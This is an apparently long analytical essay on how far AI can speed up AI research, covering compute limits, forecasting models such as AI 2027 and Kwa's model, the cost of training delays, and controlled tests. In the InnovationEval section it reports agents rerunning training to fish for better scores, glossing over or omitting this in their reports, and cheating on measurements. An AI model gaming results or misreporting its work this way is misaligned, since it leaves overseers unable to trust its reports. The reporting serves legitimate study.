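Forethought gives several reasons to think compute will limit AI research less than machinery limits a factory. The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold change extrapolates far beyond the data. The estimates also count workers without considering how good they are. In a survey Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at any given level of capability.

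The feedback loop could slow if small experiments don't show what works in the largest models. Forethought argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that such experiments aren't strictly necessary, but they could still be important. The number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, which may have hidden the effect of having fewer near-frontier experiments.

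Forethought's best guess corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new chips. For σ in this range, it expects compute to matter little at first and a great deal later. In the table, the value of σ makes a noticeable difference even early on. With 1,000 times as much labour, research goes 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1.

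Small experiments may be more informative than researchers have assumed. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data, can hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers had considered these laws unreliable for small models. The laws hold provided that researchers first search hard for the best training settings. Lourie and colleagues could not fit a usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. The law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip.

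AI agents are well suited to running hundreds of tests that each need little compute. Lourie and colleagues used such tests to work out where to place a standard component of language models, a question that had taken the field years to settle. But small errors still compound when a researcher extrapolates from small models to large ones. The largest model in the study had 268 million parameters, and the method doesn't cover research on training data.

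AI agents have also drawn the wrong conclusions from small experiments. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters, then moved to a 22-million-parameter classifier and a harder set of images. Some of its findings reversed. For example, training on blends of two images lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the small classifier but raised it by 0.77 points in the larger one. The agent carried its old settings over and didn't recheck them until a person told it to. The reversals may have come from the harder images rather than the larger classifier, but failing to recheck old findings would waste compute either way.

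For some agents, compute isn't the main limit yet. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's Codex agent had much faster chips for the same research projects, the average score of its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concluded that poor experiment design was holding the agent back. If agents become good at designing experiments, compute may become the main limit just when forecasters expect the greatest acceleration.

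### Methods that work best at large scale

Some of the best methods save little compute in small models and a great deal in large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 paper's main model assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and the paper found little sign in past models that the savings grow with scale.

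In Gundlach and colleagues' tests on small models, the main improvements together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

They found a likely explanation by comparing designs at different scales. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. Transformers, the design behind nearly all of today's models, then replaced them. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a 29th as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they estimate that the change of design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Balancing model size and training data better reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and that reduction also grows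 with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain when they include the smaller improvements, and these two changes contribute 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The exact numbers are uncertain because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, which makes the extrapolation very long, and because a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Their study also stops in 2023, before companies began training models extensively to reason step by step. Still, its experiments give serious reason to doubt the assumption that progress in methods is independent of compute.

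If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the historical growth in algorithmic efficiency came from using existing inventions at ever larger scale, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing. GovAI therefore warns that estimates of the returns to research based on this period may be too high for a world with fixed compute. It adds that they may also be too low, for example because they ignore improvements made after the first stage of training.

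Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is 10, raising algorithm quality from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. After that, even a thousandfold improvement in algorithms adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, in reply, that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stayed fixed, AI researchers could look for methods that make the most of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

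Scale also makes past efficiency trends hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that share one modern design but use more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A forecaster using the LSTM comparison would report rapid algorithmic progress even though the design had not changed.

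The next big improvement might look mediocre in small tests and show its full benefit only in a large training run. A shortage of compute would make such an improvement harder to find, and finding it could cause a jump in progress with no sign of it in earlier trends.

### Training time and data

A new model can't help design its successor until its own training is finished, and GovAI notes that training runs can take three months or more. If research sped up but training runs stayed this long, progress would come in larger steps from one model to the next.

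Forethought points out that companies could use gains in algorithmic efficiency to shorten training runs. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency tripled ten times a year, instead of once as in the familiar trend. A company that waited two months would then have methods about six times as efficient, and one month of training would give it about twice the effective compute of a three-month run started today, by the same date. Faster progress therefore favours shorter runs. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run, which takes less time. GovAI considers it unclear how far these workarounds can go. Some steps have to follow one another, so the loop can't become arbitrarily fast.

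Running out of data would affect some capabilities more than others. GovAI cites a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to show an AI how to do a task it already does better than they can. In mathematics and programming, companies now let models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. AI research suits this approach fairly well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In biology, feedback often depends on slow and expensive laboratory work.

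Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis arguing that most of this progress comes from better data. They suspect that filtering the text used in early training gives a one-off gain, while AI could keep producing better exercises for the later stages. They also cite research suggesting that most new algorithms make better use of available data, in which case a data shortage would matter less.

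### Growth spurts

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model development than others. Suppose that training involves two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cunningham and colleagues write overall efficiency A as:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI doubles the efficiency of the second process, the whole becomes 1.33 times as efficient. A tenfold improvement makes it 1.82 times as efficient, and no improvement to that process can make the whole more than twice as efficient. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of working time. Progress speeds up while AI improves the part it is good at, then stalls because the other part uses nearly all the compute.

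Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A growth spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the program's speed.

The largest early gains will probably come where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run. Designing a new architecture is harder to judge, so AI may help less with it. A test by METR, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, offers some evidence that early gains tail off. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human effort kept producing gains, at a cost of about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they give only a rough idea of where the limit lies.

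Growth spurts can mislead forecasters in both directions. Someone who fits a trend during a spurt will predict milestones too early. During the stall that follows, a forecaster may conclude that automation will no longer speed up progress, but a new model that can improve the neglected component may then start another spurt.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

The feedback loop depends only on the skills that AI needs to improve its successors. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, from a broad one that also covers the skills most of the economy needs. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably extend to programming, mathematics and other fields where a computer can quickly check the answer, while AI would progress much more slowly in work whose results are harder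 to check.

If AI improves much faster at easily checked tasks than at others, a forecast for AI in general would be of little use. AI might prove difficult theorems years earlier than past trends implied, but learn to manage a construction project no earlier than they implied. A capabilities index based mostly on easily checked tasks could also mislead, because it would rise much faster than AI's usefulness elsewhere.

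A narrow acceleration might also not produce the ideas needed for a broad one. Agents that excel at raising benchmark scores may be poor at inventing ways for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. But Cunningham and colleagues note that such an agent might find a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Skills that had lagged for years could then improve quickly, with little warning from past trends.

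## What forecasting models say about dates

To forecast a date, a forecaster has to put a number on each of these conditions. A simulation model starts from today's AI capability and research effort, then calculates step by step how much research people and AI do, how much that research improves AI, and how much of the next round of research the improved AI can take over. The forecast is the date on which capability crosses some threshold. Since nobody knows the right numbers, modellers usually run the simulation many times with numbers drawn at random from ranges they find plausible, then report the median date and the spread.

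### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind is in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes the simulation behind the scenario's final stage. It assumes, rather than forecasts, that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027, as in the scenario, and estimates how long superintelligence would take from there with no growth in training compute. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

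A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Three more milestones follow. For each step from one milestone to the next, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years people would need without help from AI and with a fixed stock of chips. They also estimated how much faster algorithms would improve with the AI available at each milestone.

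| Milestone | Years for people alone to reach the next one (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI | Median date (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 (1.5–10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best person but faster | 19 (2.3–380) | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027–March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best person | 95 (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027–2034) |
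| Artificial superintelligence, vastly better at every cognitive task | – | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027–after 2100) |

The four years in the first row combine three possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, and a 25% chance that developers would only need to build new training exercises, which would take people about two years. The remaining 60% covers cases where the missing skills need much more compute or a scientific advance, each of which would take about five years. The speed-up of 5 also comes from a rough breakdown, in which coding might go about 100 times as fast but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to try next.

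Four years of human work would take almost ten months at 5 times the human pace and about two months at 25 times. In the simulation, the pace rises gradually from 5 to 25 times, and the median is about four months. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a longer combined estimate for the same step, between six and seven months.

This forecast depends almost entirely on its assumed speed-ups. The median human-only times add up to 118 years, and the simulation compresses them into 13 months. If AI sped up research by half as much at every stage, the same steps would take 26 months and superintelligence would arrive in the spring of 2029. The human-only times are even less certain than the speed-ups, since the interval for the last one runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive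 judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. I read April 2028 as the result of a set of guesses, but the forecast is still useful for seeing which guesses affect the date most.

### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025, the same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, a single model that covers the periods before and after full coding automation. It put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. A large part of the change came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated, and this assumption alone moved the dates by years.

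The new model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Before this milestone, AI speeds up research mainly by writing code. After it, AI's research taste matters most, and the model has a parameter for how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable. Kokotajlo's median for this parameter was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. According to the AI Futures Project, changing only this parameter to Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

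The model also has to specify how capable an automated coder would be. It originally used METR's time horizons for this, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, AI company revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight.

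A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses for its three parameters were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold uplift of 20 for an automated coder. With those values, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The date depends far more on the starting uplift and the doubling time than on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months, the figure the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, brings the date forward to November 2027. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, delays it to the spring of 2030.

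Forecast dates have quickly moved earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their August dates were only slightly earlier than these. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

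They reached the new dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
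| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

In the last method, the group kept the model's existing parameter ranges, ran the simulation and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. In most of the remaining runs, AI already had strong research taste by September 2026, so the next milestone came very soon. When the group also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution had to grow more slowly than in most runs that met the November condition alone.

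Very few runs pass this filter. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by that month was less than 4%. When an event this unlikely happens, the model's parameters or its structure may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues investigated both possibilities but reached no firm conclusion. The February date assumes that only the parameters were wrong, so it deserves less trust than its precision suggests.

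Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but objects to how the group used them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the estimate concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer usually think the difficulty is collecting data from fields outside AI research, and faster progress at Anthropic is not evidence against that. Tadepalli also thinks that growth in experiment compute probably drove much of the acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution was below 1.7 and the filter selects the wrong runs.

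### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR thought the AI Futures Model was too complex to understand easily and too sensitive to time horizons. In February 2026 he published a much smaller one, which took about 15 hours to build and write up, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations. The first is a version of the Jones equation:

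growth rate of A = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Dividing L by 1 − f expresses Amdahl's law, since the tasks AI does never delay research and the human researchers move to the remaining tasks. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute add to research, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

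The second equation determines how much AI can automate:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (A × C))^v)

A × C is effective compute, and E is the amount at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The share of tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, rises fastest around 50%, and then approaches 100% without reaching it. The exponent v sets how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows.

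| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25–50%, an uplift of 1.33 to 2 |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share of returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| How fast ideas get harder to find, β | 0.3–1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
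| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly, from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa calls these figures "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. With the range for 1/v, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, and going from 50% to 99% takes about 1,000 to 240 million times as much. On these assumptions, effective compute was growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6) in January 2026. If that pace held, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

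The median date for 99% automation is 2032 (Kwa gives both the middle and the end of the year). By 2035, most runs have algorithms at least 1,000 times as efficient as today's and 300 to 3,000 times as much research output. The model produces these results even though three of its assumptions are deliberately conservative: time horizons do not grow faster than exponentially, AI never automates everything, and more work on one task can't make up for less on another. However, Kwa also lets labour and compute substitute for each other slightly more easily than the AI Futures Model does (an elasticity of 1 instead of about 0.87), which makes the forecast less conservative.

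In the sensitivity analysis, Kwa fixed one parameter at a time and let the others vary, and only two made much difference. A β of 0.9, meaning that ideas quickly get harder to find, moves the median to 2034. Slow automation also delays it, but 1/v alone has to exceed 3.6 to move the median to 2036. Labour's share of returns barely matters, because automation multiplies labour while chip purchases multiply compute, so research speeds up whichever of the two counts for more.

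In Kwa's model of AI research automation, automation is mainly a result of AI progress and only modestly speeds it up. With every parameter in the middle of its range, the model's two equations give 99% automation around the start of 2033. If AI's help with research is frozen at its January 2026 level while the rest of the model runs as before, that date slips by less than a year. Labour's exponent is about 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only 2.6. Most of the growth in research output comes from compute, which increases about 1,000-fold by 2035.

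In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, removing AI's help has a much larger effect, stretching one year into more than a century. This is compatible with Kwa's model because the two cover different periods. Kwa's model covers the years before full automation, when the numbers of people and chips are still increasing quickly, and leaves out superhuman research taste. The takeoff forecast begins after coding is automated, holds training compute fixed, and includes AI with research skills that no person has. A forecaster who accepts both would expect automation to change the dates of early milestones by months and the dates of later ones by decades.

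Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That seems too strong to me. The conclusion depends on growth in effective compute continuing to automate real tasks along the assumed curve, and Kwa lists this relationship as one of the two main uncertainties, along with how to measure algorithmic progress. Even at 99% automation, people would still do the remaining 1%, which may include much of the judgement that good research requires.

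### One assumption and twenty-one years

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, by Kwa's count. One of them, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of the time horizon needs more or less additional effective compute than the one before. Changing it can move the model's forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The forecast date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, because the forecast extrapolates over many doublings. Suppose an automated coder needs a time horizon 15 doublings longer than today's, the next doubling takes five months, and effective compute grows steadily. If every doubling is equally hard, the automated coder arrives in a little over six years. If each is 10% easier than the last, it arrives in 3.3 years, and if each is 10% harder, it takes more than 13. The first two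 doublings take 10, 9.5 and 10.5 months respectively, and no existing benchmark could reliably detect differences that small.

Kwa avoids the problem by leaving out time horizons and directly estimating how much of the work AI can do. The AI Futures Project moved in the same direction in August, when it gave uplift the most weight. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but it provides a clearer threshold for an automated coder and requires less extrapolation. Neither approach removes the uncertainty about the shape of the curve. Kwa assumes an S-curve that levels off just below 100%, while the AI Futures Model assumes one that levels off at about 105%, which lets AI eventually do everything. The data so far come from the lower and middle parts of the curve, so they can't show which assumption is right.

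Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model also leave out the wider economy. In both, compute grows on a schedule fixed in advance, however useful AI becomes. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, includes the slower loop in which AI's effects on the economy feed back into AI progress through revenue and chips. Some forecasters correct for the missing loop by hand. The AI Futures Project explains that Lifland shortens the AI Futures Model's estimate of the time from automated coder to superintelligence because AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the economy in general. Halstead puts a randomly chosen upper limit, in some runs as short as two years, on the time from automated coder to AI that matches or beats the best specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. These corrections may well be sensible, but they make the published dates partly a matter of personal judgement.

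### Forecasts for 2026 and what happened

AI 2027 made enough specific predictions for its writers to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, found that measured progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% when more data came in. By August the AI Futures Project put the range at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The scenario described early 2026 well, calling it "Coding Automation", and was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind. It wrongly predicted that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, and its worst numerical error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI.

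The most important prediction for the feedback loop is how much AI speeds up research. In August, the speedup was well behind the scenario, further behind than most other measures. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that it was five months ahead. AI improved in those three months, but a change this large also shows how poorly anyone can measure the quantity these models depend on most.

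Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared AI 2027 with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and reached the opposite conclusion. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times those OpenAI measured and 114 times those Google measured. Both findings could be correct, because AI may speed up a company's research by doing a huge number of short tasks. But a model that uses time horizons to predict automation would then have got the speed-up right for the wrong reason, or got both the speed-up and the reason wrong.

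METR's November estimate would be equally hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. With middle values for the exponents, AI has to automate 92% of tasks, multiplying research labour 12-fold, to make algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast. In the model, AI automates only a little over half of tasks in November 2026. Either automation is much further along than Kwa assumed, or labour contributes more to progress than his exponents imply, or Tadepalli is right that much of the acceleration came from experiment compute.

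Forecasters in other fields would settle such questions with a backtest, running a model on old data and comparing its predictions with what followed. Kwa thinks this is probably not feasible here, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. If AI could do 5% of the tasks at the end of 2024, for example, research output would rise by only about 1% in Kwa's equations. Estimates of past algorithmic progress are far too rough to detect an effect that small, so a model with a strong feedback loop and a model with none would fit those years equally well. Older data can help to estimate how fast ideas get harder to find, but they contain almost no information about what happens when AI does most of the research.

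Agreement between forecasting methods is a weak substitute for a test. In August, forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made the AI Futures Project somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They moved their dates sharply less than three months later.

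### What a six-week training delay costs

These models can also estimate how much a policy would slow AI down. In late November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards (Associated Press, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The delay applies to pretraining, which will now start in January at the earliest (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

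Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, but its research continued. Staff and existing AI models keep improving the methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January will be better than a November run would have been. The company loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If the new model would make research 5% faster than the current one does, that loss sets progress back by about two days. At 7%, the setback is nearly three days.

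By the same arithmetic, if a new model doubled the pace of research, the delay would set progress back three weeks. The effect of a pause therefore depends on when it happens, and grows as each new model contributes more to building the next. It also depends on what the company pauses. A six-week halt to research, training and experiments would set progress back about six weeks.

A waiting rule that applies to every new model delays progress more than postponing a single run, even if each wait is shorter. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice throughout the transition would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waiting 60 to 90 days each time, starting in January 2027,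 would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The later milestone is delayed more because each generation of models starts helping with the next one late, and the lost time accumulates.

The AI Futures Project could make these estimates because its model began to simulate training runs explicitly in August. Before that, the model applied better methods to the leading AI as soon as researchers found them, so postponing a run would have had no effect in the model. The change also made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. All the delay estimates still come from the model that gave the November acceleration less than a 4% chance, and Lifland describes the estimates for the waiting periods as highly uncertain. The ranking of the policies is more believable than the number of days, because it follows from whether a policy interrupts the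 feedback loop once or in every generation.

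## How well AI does AI research in controlled tests

Forecasting models depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research, but much of the public evidence comes from examples that AI companies choose to report. METR (2026) points out that these reports lean towards successes and make it hard to tell how much AI contributed compared with people. In a controlled test, researchers give the same work to people with and without AI, or to people and AI agents separately, and compare the results.

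### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, AI made experienced software developers slower, according to a randomised trial that METR (2026) has since tried to repeat. Sixteen developers picked 246 tasks, most of them an hour or two long, from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

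That trial used tools that are long obsolete, but the gap it found between perceived and measured productivity is still a reason to discount self-reports. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had added to the value of their work, perhaps because they had the trial in mind. If people still overestimate their speed-up by a factor of 1.5, the reported threefold speed-up is actually twofold, but nobody has measured the error for current tools.

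METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten developers from the original trial, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the late-2025 confidence intervals include zero. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) disagrees with people who read the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity gain. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

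The trial broke down because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of the participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI. One left out any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. With AI, five of them take 18 hours each and five take two, so the total falls from 200 hours to 100, a saving of 50%. If the developer submits to the trial only the five tasks that AI speeds up least, the measured saving is 10%.

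METR regards its speed-up estimates as likely lower bounds. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to 20% by adjusting for differences between tasks and developers, using values deliberately chosen to be on the high side. No adjustment can account for the kinds of task that nobody submitted. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their recorded task times unreliable.

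METR is considering other designs, but each has drawbacks. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would give them less reason to withhold individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Trials like these become less reliable as AI becomes more useful, so they're a poor way to track how fast uplift is growing. They also cover ordinary software work, which is only part of AI research.

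### Whole research projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI asks an AI agent to invent a training method without human help. For comparison, Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had to find a new method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access.

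Only Sol improved on the existing method, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method produced no gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements that came from luck, the figure fell to 15%.

Both agents wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average come out about 1.5 points too high. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning training "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the reruns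 only in passing, and Sol's left them out. (Cheating also distorts other measurements of Sol. METR (2026) put its time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 270 if it counts as success.)

Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they only had to carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but never mentioned SDPO in its report. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the original result, so a shortage of ideas can't be the only obstacle.

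InnovationEval covers a single invention, and its comparison puts AI at a disadvantage. SDPO is a human success good enough to publish, while many human attempts at a new method fail. Nobody gave a group of human researchers the same 3,000 GPU-hours and instructions. The 15% figure therefore doesn't mean that AI is 15% as good as a typical researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 investigate each from scratch. The original authors then graded the agent's papers. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a *Nature* article, the agent had six days and $3,000 of computing for each project. Its paper on controlling a chatbot's personality scored 2 out of 6, and its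 paper on detecting faults in a type of neural network scored 1.

The agent handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments within days and reviewed the literature convincingly. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't abandon methods that failed, and judged its own papers too leniently. It also left much of its time and compute unused, so more compute alone would probably not have saved the projects. Some outside experts think tighter controls around the model would fix part of the problem. Two projects are too few to show whether they are right, and the graders were judging rival answers to their own questions.

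### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and adapting an existing model, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers.

The model under test describes an experiment in words but can't write or run the code for it. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports back, and the model then proposes the next one. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first.

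Twenty-four researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same tasks with the same budget and the same coding agent. The agent wasn't told whether a person or a model was using it. Each researcher first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject, and none was allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the average of each model's six runs per task with the best expert attempt, which is a strict standard for the models. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, which refused one of the eight tasks, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

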